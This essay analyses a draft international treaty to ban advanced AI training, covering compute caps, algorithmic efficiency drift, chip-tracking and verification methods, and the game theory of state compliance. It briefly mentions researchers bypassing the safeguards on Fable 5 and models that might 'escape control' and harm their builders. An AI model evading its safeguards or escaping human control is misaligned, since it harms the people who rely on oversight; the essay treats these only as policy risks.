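Compute is a better guide because capability tends to rise with it. Developers also have to plan how much they will use before training starts, and inspectors can estimate it independently from the number of chips and the length of the run. But inspectors can't tell from compute what a model is for. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024 by the American company EvolutionaryScale, used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so its developer would have needed an exemption. Officials could not grant one automatically, since a model that designs useful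 proteins might also help to design a toxin.

A compute limit can also fail to cover work that developers do outside the training run. The draft counts only computation that adjusts a model's weights. If a company had an old model write a billion worked solutions and trained a new one on the best of them, the computation used to write them would apparently not count. The limit for older models also applies to each run separately, so someone could follow one run with another, although inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP.

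Benchmark scores are closer to what a ban is really about. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and one benchmark is useful only over a narrow range, because weak models score almost nothing on a hard one and strong models score almost full marks on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

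score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Fitting the formula to all the scores puts every model on a single scale.

A legislature could in principle set a limit on that scale, but a single score doesn't show which tasks a model is good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on coding than the formula predicted and worse on a test with images. A limit might therefore allow a model that was excellent at hacking but bad at reading maps. Scores also depend on how testers phrase the questions and how long they let the model think. Once a score had legal consequences, a developer would have a reason to keep it low, for example by not training the model on the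 subjects tested.

Direct evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a pathogen, come closest to measuring the harm a ban is meant to prevent. But a model may pass a written test in virology without being much help in a laboratory. Testers may also miss a dangerous ability because they didn't find the right approach. In June 2026, reports that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5 reached the US government only after Anthropic had released the model. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could also make an old model much better at a critical task.

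The most sensible design uses compute to decide which models officials examine, and evaluations to decide what happens to them. The draft does this between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where inspectors can ask for copies of a model partway through training. Above 10²⁴ FLOP the ban is based on compute alone, so it matters a great deal whether that threshold continues to correspond to the same level of capability.

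### How a fixed cap drifts

It doesn't keep its meaning for long, because better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. If that compute falls by a factor g every year, we can convert the cap into its equivalent at the start:

equivalent compute at the start = cap × gʸᵉᵃʳˢ

If g is 3, then after three years 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ achieved at the start. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for GPT-4. If g is 6, the figure is about 2.2 × 10²⁶. The last column below shows how long it would take for a developer to match Grok 4, with its estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, without breaking the cap:

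| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP matches after three years | Years until it matches 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 |
| 20-fold | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 |

A fixed cap would still slow progress considerably. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) breaks recent growth into three factors. Compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending about 2.5-fold, and efficiency about 3-fold, which multiply to about 11-fold a year. Once developers reached the cap, more money and better chips would no longer let them legally train larger models, and only the efficiency gain would remain. Growth would then fall from about 3.5 doublings a year to about 1.6.

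### Threefold or sixtyfold?

Estimates of the yearly rate differ widely. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. The 95 per cent interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The paper covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and left out most of the tuning that now follows.

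In 2025 Ho and colleagues made a new estimate with their single scale. They assumed that capability depends on training compute F in this way:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because each family used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly fall in compute needed:

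e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around that estimate is 1 to 50, mostly because the three model families give different results. The first two Llama families imply falls of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. The authors were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they estimated a ninefold fall, with a range of 3 to 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate of two- to sixfold.

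The highest estimate came from MIRI itself, a month after the draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. The trend lines through these models showed the compute needed falling by a median of 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by the author's judgement gave 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

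These figures include the tuning after pre-training, which makes them more relevant to current models. They may be too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. They also measure how quickly developers catch up with a level someone has already reached, and some of that speed probably comes from training on stronger models' answers. Under a ban, developers would have no new, stronger models to learn from, so progress beyond today's best would probably be slower.

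A single yearly rate may be the wrong way to describe the problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce past gains by adding and removing individual improvements. For small models, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, whereas the 2024 paper estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Even with other improvements from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

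They found that much of the rest depends on scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By their extrapolation, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured logarithmically. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this dependence on scale as a weakness in standard estimates.

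This is fairly good news for a ban, because a cap on training runs would also block efficiency gains that appear only in larger runs. But Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to larger ones. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is far larger than theirs, and about three times as large as GPT-3's, so many gains that depend on scale would already be available below the cap.

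Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. By the 2024 paper's estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. If officials reviewed the cap once a year, a discovery like that could leave it too high for months before the next review.

### Thinking for longer

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute people use when they run it. Since late 2024, developers have released "reasoning" models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. An answer that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that takes 1,000, and none of that compute counts towards the training total. A user can also ask for a hundred answers and keep the best.

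This can make a large difference. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the speed-up began some months before the first of these came out, so reasoning can't explain all of it.

Long reasoning is also getting cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a difficult science test fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

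The draft treaty deals with this only indirectly. It lets people keep running existing models, on the grounds that in August 2025 there was no obvious sign that those models could do much to bring about superintelligence. It says that if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Ten months later the US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of what users might do with them. Such misuse isn't the same as a catastrophe, but governments that signed the treaty now would have to decide which existing models could stay in service.

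A ban would be hard to enforce against open models. Anyone with sixteen H100s, a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring, could run DeepSeek's V3 around the clock. The chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, and V3's 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about half of that.

### The price of holding the line

Scher and colleagues anticipate the drift, so they set the cap low, let officials lower it further, and restrict the research that causes the drift.

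A low cap would delay a dangerous model, but nobody knows for how long. Suppose such a model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty begins. Developers could build one within the cap after about six years if better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, four years if they cut it sixfold, or a little over two if they cut it twentyfold. If 10²⁶ FLOP were enough at the start, the times would be about four years, two and a half, and one and a half. All of these fall far short of the decades that the authors think they may need, so a low cap isn't enough by itself.

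Lowering the cap would keep the permitted models at roughly the same level of capability. Officials would also have to reduce the size of cluster that can escape monitoring, because a smaller one could now do the same work. To stand still for three years, they would need these changes:

| Limit | At the start | After three years at 3-fold | After three years at 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
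| Approval needed above | 10²² FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chips monitored above | 16 H100s | 0.6 of an H100 | 0.07 of an H100 |

If progress is threefold a year, the cap would be too low after two years to allow a repeat of GPT-3's 2020 training run. After three years, it would forbid a run that a university could complete in four weeks on 16 H100s. If progress is sixfold a year, the cap after three years would forbid some runs that the original treaty allowed without permission.

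The chip limit would cover some computers in ordinary households. The limit is six-tenths of an H100, or a total processing performance (TPP) of about 9,400. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so a computer with two of them would need monitoring. At sixfold progress the limit would be about 1,200, and one card would have about four times that. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

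The restrictions on research therefore have to slow the drift enough that officials rarely need to lower the limits. The cap itself would help, since researchers could no longer test ideas in very large training runs, but the restrictions would still have to cover much of ordinary science. Export controls generally exempt published research, whereas the treaty would make publishing some of it an offence. The proposal's closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

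It is also hard to separate general research from the work on particular applications that the treaty encourages. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, which looks like an application. Nobody reading their proposal beforehand could have known that the transformer would become the basis of nearly every large language model. Approving such a project might let through years of progress at once, but refusing it would mean banning research on translation. The treaty proposal aims for narrow restrictions with little effect outside AI, but acknowledges that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

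Hardware research has the same problem. A better way to stack memory or remove heat might improve AI chips, phones and hospital scanners. The treaty restricts advances in making "AI-relevant" chips and their components, so a manufacturer might have to ask permission for work meant for phones.

Someone would have to keep making these decisions. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If either government thought the new limit would hurt its universities or chip industry more than its rival's, it could refuse, and the old threshold would return while the compute needed to build a dangerous model kept falling.

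## Could a hidden violation be found?

A limit on training is of little use if governments can't tell when someone breaks it. A violator could do forbidden work in a data centre that inspectors know about, or in one they don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the inspectors' job into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as reported, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. A rational violator will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 30 per cent in hidden ones, the violator would use a hidden one and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

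The chance of finding a hidden cluster depends mostly on its size, which we can work out from the training run it is meant for.

### Four megawatts or four hundred

At 40 per cent of its peak speed for 100 days, one H100 performs:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs about 2,900 chips, and a run of 10²⁷ needs about 290,000. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, but the servers, network and cooling roughly double that. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the total for 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put it at about 150. The table uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

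| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 370 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 3,700 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 37,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | 370,000 |

At 2025 prices, the chips for the largest run would cost about $9 billion. The site would need high-voltage power lines, extensive cooling equipment and a large construction workforce, so suppliers, electricity companies and many workers would know about it. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so intelligence agencies could look at all of them. A 4-megawatt cluster would be one of thousands of similar size, nearly all doing ordinary work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of detection methods, concludes that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would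 be difficult, though nobody could rule it out completely.

The first row shows the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A violator could exceed it with a few hundred chips, far too few for anyone to expect to detect from outside. But a violator with only 2,900 hidden chips would need 27 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If a dangerous model takes that much compute, inspectors can miss many small clusters without disaster.

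This reassurance gets weaker with time. Chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and at the lower of the usual estimates, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold. Together they cut the power needed 4.8-fold a year:

400 MW ÷ 4.8³ ≈ 3.6 MW

After three years, the once-conspicuous project is as small as the inconspicuous one. A violator limited to old chips would benefit only from the better methods and would still need about 15 megawatts.

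### What inspectors could use

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of verification methods by feasibility and by how long governments would need to design and introduce them. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They assume as much political will as the United States had after 11 September 2001, and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings. Both work at MIRI, and Scher later led the work on the draft treaty, so they would like verification to succeed.

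| Method | What it observes | Access needed | Scher and Thiergart's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is | Reports from owners | High, under a year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether registered chips are there | Entry to data centres | High, under a year |
| Satellite images | Buildings, power lines, waste heat | None | High, under a year |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | A secret key inside the chip | High, 2–4 years |
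| Repeating part of the work | Whether chips did the reported work | Code, data and weights | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Secure devices beside chips | What each chip computes | Physical access to fit them | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Informants and interviews | What staff know | Contact with staff | High, under a year |

The ratings describe whether governments could introduce a method, not whether it would catch anyone. Governments already have satellites, for example, but Scher and Thiergart think images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and may not even distinguish it from a factory.

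### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips instead of searching for suspicious buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could enter each chip in the register at the factory, then visit data centres to check whether the chips are where their owners report. They could check a random sample at each site. If 5 per cent of a site's chips were missing, an inspector who looked for 60 chosen at random from the register would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and guarded exits could help monitor the site between visits.

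Chips could also help report their own location. Each chip would store its own secret key. A server would send a message that only the chip with the right key could answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. If a chip registered in Osaka replied that quickly to a server there, it could not be in Shanghai. The method depends on the key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state.

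The biggest gap is the chips that manufacturers have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million AI chips produced, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It estimates that they could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to firms with nothing to hide. But if they were all as fast as H100s, they could support three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once, so the register alone couldn't rule out even a very large hidden cluster. The smuggling cases also show that knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is.

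This gap should shrink if governments control new production. Old chips fail, and they fall further behind new ones each year. A register started today would be weakest in its first few years, when the untracked chips are still competitive.

### Looking from outside

Inspectors can use satellites, heat sensors and electricity records without entering the building. *How to Catch a GPU* groups such methods by the cooperation they need. A government can use some of them on its own, but others require access to the inspected country's airspace or help from its electricity companies. A country that wanted to prove it was complying could offer both.

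These methods would probably work well together for finding a 400-megawatt site. Analysts could notice the construction, compare it with declared projects and ask for a visit. Analysts looking for smaller sites would mostly find false leads. Even if they wrongly suspected only 1 per cent of 10,000 ordinary data centres, they would have 100 false leads to investigate.

Spreading training over several sites makes a violation harder to find. Developers used to need all their chips in one place because the chips exchange data constantly, but better methods and faster connections are making this less necessary. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to worry about clusters of around 5,000 chips, each of which draws about 6 megawatts. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for hidden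 clusters as useful supplements to their main layers of verification.

### What are the declared chips doing?

Even if inspectors found all 20,000 chips in the imaginary laboratory, they would still have to establish what the chips compute. If the laboratory proved what 95 per cent of the 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its 100-day run was for, the other 5 per cent would be 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the draft treaty's limit. To rule out a forbidden run, it would have to account for more than 98.5 per cent. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 86 per cent would be enough. A low limit therefore makes declared sites, as well as hidden ones, harder to check.

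The most thorough check is to repeat some of the training. Inspectors would take a checkpoint that the developer saved during training, along with the code and data for the next stretch, and rerun that stretch on other chips. If the result matched the developer's next checkpoint, they could be fairly confident that the training had happened as reported. Checking a few stretches chosen at random would take only a fraction of the original compute.

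But the code, data and weights are a developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would have to do the work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart think building one could take one to six years. Researchers also have to make sure nobody can produce a false record that passes the test.

A simpler method limits how much data can leave a small group of chips. Chips training a model together have to share their adjustments to its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, a full set of adjustments takes up 140 gigabytes. A chatbot producing 32,000 tokens a second sends only about 128,000 bytes a second. If the limit were set at that rate, one full set of adjustments would take nearly 13 days to leave the group, and training needs many thousands of them. The chips could still serve users, but they could hardly take part in a large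 training run.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips. A group of 128 H100s would need about 230 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself. Inspectors could enforce the limit with existing network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need something soon. But it would interfere with services that send images or video, and officials might have to tighten it as developers learned to train with less communication.

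Inspectors could also attach power meters, or devices that record the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues call these off-chip layers. They can work with chips that the inspectors don't trust, but power readings give only a rough idea of what a chip is doing. Precise accounting might require making and installing millions of devices, one for nearly every chip.

### Devices that watch the chip

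Engineers could instead put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. This is usually called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could count the chip's operations, save samples of its memory, or stop it from working with unapproved chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that such devices could confirm how much compute and data a training run used and how many parameters the model has. The devices can't verify anything about data centres that don't have them.

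Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Building the same functions into new chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to design them and replace the old ones. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have announced or introduced a related feature, Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

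Trust is the harder problem, because Chinese officials would have to believe that an American company had not hidden a weakness in its chips, and American officials would have to believe the same of Huawei. Devices added later are easier to agree on, since both governments could examine a simple design and watch the devices being made.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon such checks could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. *If you can't trust then verify* presents a newer draft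 scheme for checks inside data centres and says that many pieces still need extensive work. These views are compatible because hardly anyone has yet made the serious effort that the Oxford estimate assumes.

### People who know

A large AI project needs many people, and any of them might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, by Baker and colleagues' count. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is:

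1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94 per cent

With 30 people, it is only 26 per cent. The people in a secret state project would not be a random sample, so the true figures could be much lower. But these numbers leave out construction workers, suppliers and officials, some of whom would also have to know.

The main advantage of informants is that governments can start using them immediately. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants.

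Detection would also rely heavily on spies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But a country that distrusts the United States has little reason to accept an accusation based on American intelligence that it can't examine.

Automation could make informants less useful. If AI systems take over most of the programming and research, a secret project will need fewer people. AI systems don't have the consciences or families that might lead a person to report a violation, though developers could train them to report one. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and the staff who maintain data centres.

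### Research on eight chips

Checks on chips work best for large training runs, but the draft treaty would also forbid research that makes those runs more efficient. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and eight fit in one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, and researchers can also work out ideas on a whiteboard without using any chips.

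He lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research, though he says some are only preventive measures. Informants and intelligence are his best options for secret projects. For known AI companies he favours automatic checks, such as having an AI system read their code and alert a human inspector only if it finds signs of forbidden work. He also suggests stationing auditors inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978.

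Scher also proposes that inspectors review the training code on all known large clusters to look for undeclared methods. Someone who found a better method in secret could then use it only on hidden chips. This makes it even more important to find hidden data centres, which Scher calls the most difficult challenge.

Restrictions may still work without catching everyone, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If 10 per cent remained and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly improvement would become:

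3⁰·¹ ≈ 1.12, or about 12 per cent a year

A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would then come within the treaty's limit after about 63 years instead of six. That would greatly improve the treaty's prospects, but Scher acknowledges that the estimate is speculative. The people who continued the research despite the restrictions would probably include some of the most determined and best funded. If existing AI models become good enough to do the research, a small group with hidden chips could also accomplish much more than its members could alone. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify such restrictions.

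### Uranium and silicon

Supporters of an AI treaty often point to nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that bombs use, and weapons designers usually want about 90 per cent. A country therefore needs an enrichment plant, often with thousands of centrifuges, or a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. Inspectors measure the material at each stage, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that can reveal undeclared enrichment.

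*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives the IAEA's target as about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although they faced only a few serious attempts to cheat. Any violation that remains secret would be missing from that record. Weaker earlier systems missed major violations, such as the secret enrichment programme Iraq ran in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites.

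Like nuclear material, AI chips are hard to make and only a few plants can make them, so governments can track them from the start. A hidden cluster also needs electricity and maintenance for as long as it is in use, whereas stolen plutonium can sit in a vault for decades.

In most other respects, AI is harder to check than nuclear weapons. There are more than 20 million AI chips, and nearly all of them do legal work. The same chip can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, whereas a power station has no use for weapons-grade uranium. Computation also leaves no radioactive dust for inspectors to detect. And the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold every year, with no similar fall in the plutonium needed for a bomb.

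Timing also matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons. If inspectors discover that plutonium is missing, the country may still need weeks or months to turn it into a weapon. But once a developer finishes training a model, it can copy the weights to another building before inspectors arrive. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore argues that inspectors should be able to detect a violation before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. For a 100-day training run, they would have about three months, plus the time it takes to build the cluster.

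### Is a good chance of detection enough?

Defenders of verification reply that inspectors don't have to find every violation. They only have to make discovery likely enough that a government would rather not try, provided that it would pay a serious price if caught. Several imperfect methods can achieve this together. If six methods each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their chances were independent, the total would be:

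1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88 per cent

That is close to the IAEA's target. Baker and colleagues describe this kind of redundancy, with six largely independent layers: features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between them, external sensors, informants, interviews and intelligence. But a violation that escapes one method may escape others too. A country that keeps its project off the register will not invite inspectors to measure its power use, so three of the six layers might not help.

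Longer projects are also more likely to be discovered. Suppose that a secret project has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month. The chance is only about 16 per cent over a 100-day training run, but 84 per cent over three years of buying chips, building, recruiting and training. A short run on chips that a country already has would therefore be much less likely to be discovered than a large new programme.

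This reply works well against a project of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is large and slow to build. It works badly against a project near the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs few chips and may have almost no chance of being discovered. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations much harder, for example by making a forbidden run take over 100 times as long, but they do not expect it to stop every small one.

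The treaty's supporters have a particular reason to want more than deterrence, because they fear human extinction and even a 10 per cent chance of missing a violation would alarm them. A government that doesn't share this fear might see a successful violation as a permanent military advantage and accept a high risk of being caught. Deterrence is more convincing if dangerous models still need very large clusters, or if governments come to fear the models as much as the treaty's supporters do.

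### The price in secrets

Many of the first checks inspectors could introduce would take them inside data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that wider access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips by hand, install cameras and read code. This makes verification possible sooner, but governments and companies would have to trust the people they are most worried about.

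Inspection carries a real risk of espionage. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that a spy with physical access to a shared data centre could plant a device or alter the hardware without hacking anything. American officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming in 2024 because they feared surveillance. An international inspector would need access to more important sites than that one. If a model is worth billions of dollars or gives an army an advantage, a rival could gain more from stealing its weights than from any violation the inspector might find.

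Designers of verification schemes try to limit what inspectors learn. A test inside a trusted data centre could release only a "yes" or "no", and enforcing a limit on communication between groups of chips requires no access to the code. Inspectors could record how many chips a company has without learning what its models can do. There is some precedent for sharing even military information, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were while each was the other's main enemy.

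Violations would be hardest to find in military data centres. An army could reasonably refuse to let foreigners in, but other countries would then be unsure how it was using its chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities so that inspectors can visit them. That would help only if armies agreed, and they increasingly want AI for their most secret work.

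Scher also worries about governments misusing these powers against their own citizens. Software that monitors researchers for forbidden experiments could help an authoritarian government find dissidents, and a broad definition of forbidden research could give officials an excuse to suppress work they dislike. Informants pose less of this risk than constant monitoring and are quicker to introduce. But they can't prove that a country has no hidden chips, so its rivals would still want to inspect its buildings.

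## Would the states that matter join and comply?

Inspectors can report a violation but can't force a government to stop. A government tempted to build banned AI will weigh what it would gain against the chance of being caught and what other countries could do about it. For the United States and China, the gain looks enormous and the punishment weak, which is the core of the political case against a ban. Their calculation would change if they came to believe that the banned system would endanger whoever built it.

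### When does cheating pay?

Suppose that a state gains G if it secretly builds the forbidden system and loses P if other states discover the project and stop it. Complying counts as zero. If the chance of discovery is p, the state complies when:

p × P > (1 − p) × G

which is the same as:

p > G ÷ (G + P)

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the penalty is 5, the chance of discovery must exceed 10 ÷ 15, or two in three, to deter cheating. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of gain to penalty matters.

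Six equally good, independent detection methods with a combined 88 per cent chance of detecting the project would deter this state. If the project evaded three of them, the chance would drop to 66 per cent, just too low to deter it. A 100-day training run on chips the state already owned, with perhaps a 16 per cent chance of being discovered, would still tempt it unless the penalty was more than five times the gain.

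A state is less likely to comply if it fears that its rival is cheating. Suppose the state sees a one-in-four chance that its rival is secretly building the same system. It would lose 20 if only the rival had the system, a loss it could avoid by building its own. Successful cheating is then worth another 5 (a quarter of 20), so the chance of discovery has to exceed 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent, to deter cheating. The rival can reason the same way, so two governments that would both prefer a working ban may each break it.

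Danger to the builder has the opposite effect. If there is a chance q that the finished system escapes control and does harm H to the state that built it, the expected gain from success becomes:

(1 − q) × G − q × H

The last two rows of this table assume a harm of 100:

| What the state believes | Gain from success | Penalty | Discovery must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe and the rival is complying | 10 | 5 | 67% |
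| The same, but other states can barely punish it | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| The system is safe, but the rival may be cheating | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| The system has a 5% chance of escaping control | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| The system has a 10% chance of escaping control | −1 | 5 | No threat needed |

With these numbers, the gain disappears once the risk reaches about 9 per cent (10 ÷ 110). If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, a risk of 1 per cent would be enough. A state that believed this would also have less reason to cheat out of fear, because a second dangerous system at home would not protect it from a rival's. It would still want inspections to stop the rival from building one.

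But governments may not judge themselves and their rivals by the same standard. A president who trusts his own engineers and thinks his rival's are reckless will see little danger in his own project and a great deal in his rival's, so he will want to build first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this view on 20 November 2026, when he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

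### Large gains and weak penalties

President Donald Trump told reporters the same day that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. If he means it, the gain from cheating and the loss from a rival's success are both very large, and a realistic risk of being caught would rarely be enough to deter cheating.

Armies have their own reasons to want the best models. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. In September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. A training ban would not necessarily cover the software in a drone. But generals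 who expect the strongest models to decide wars will ask for an exemption, and military data centres are the hardest to inspect.

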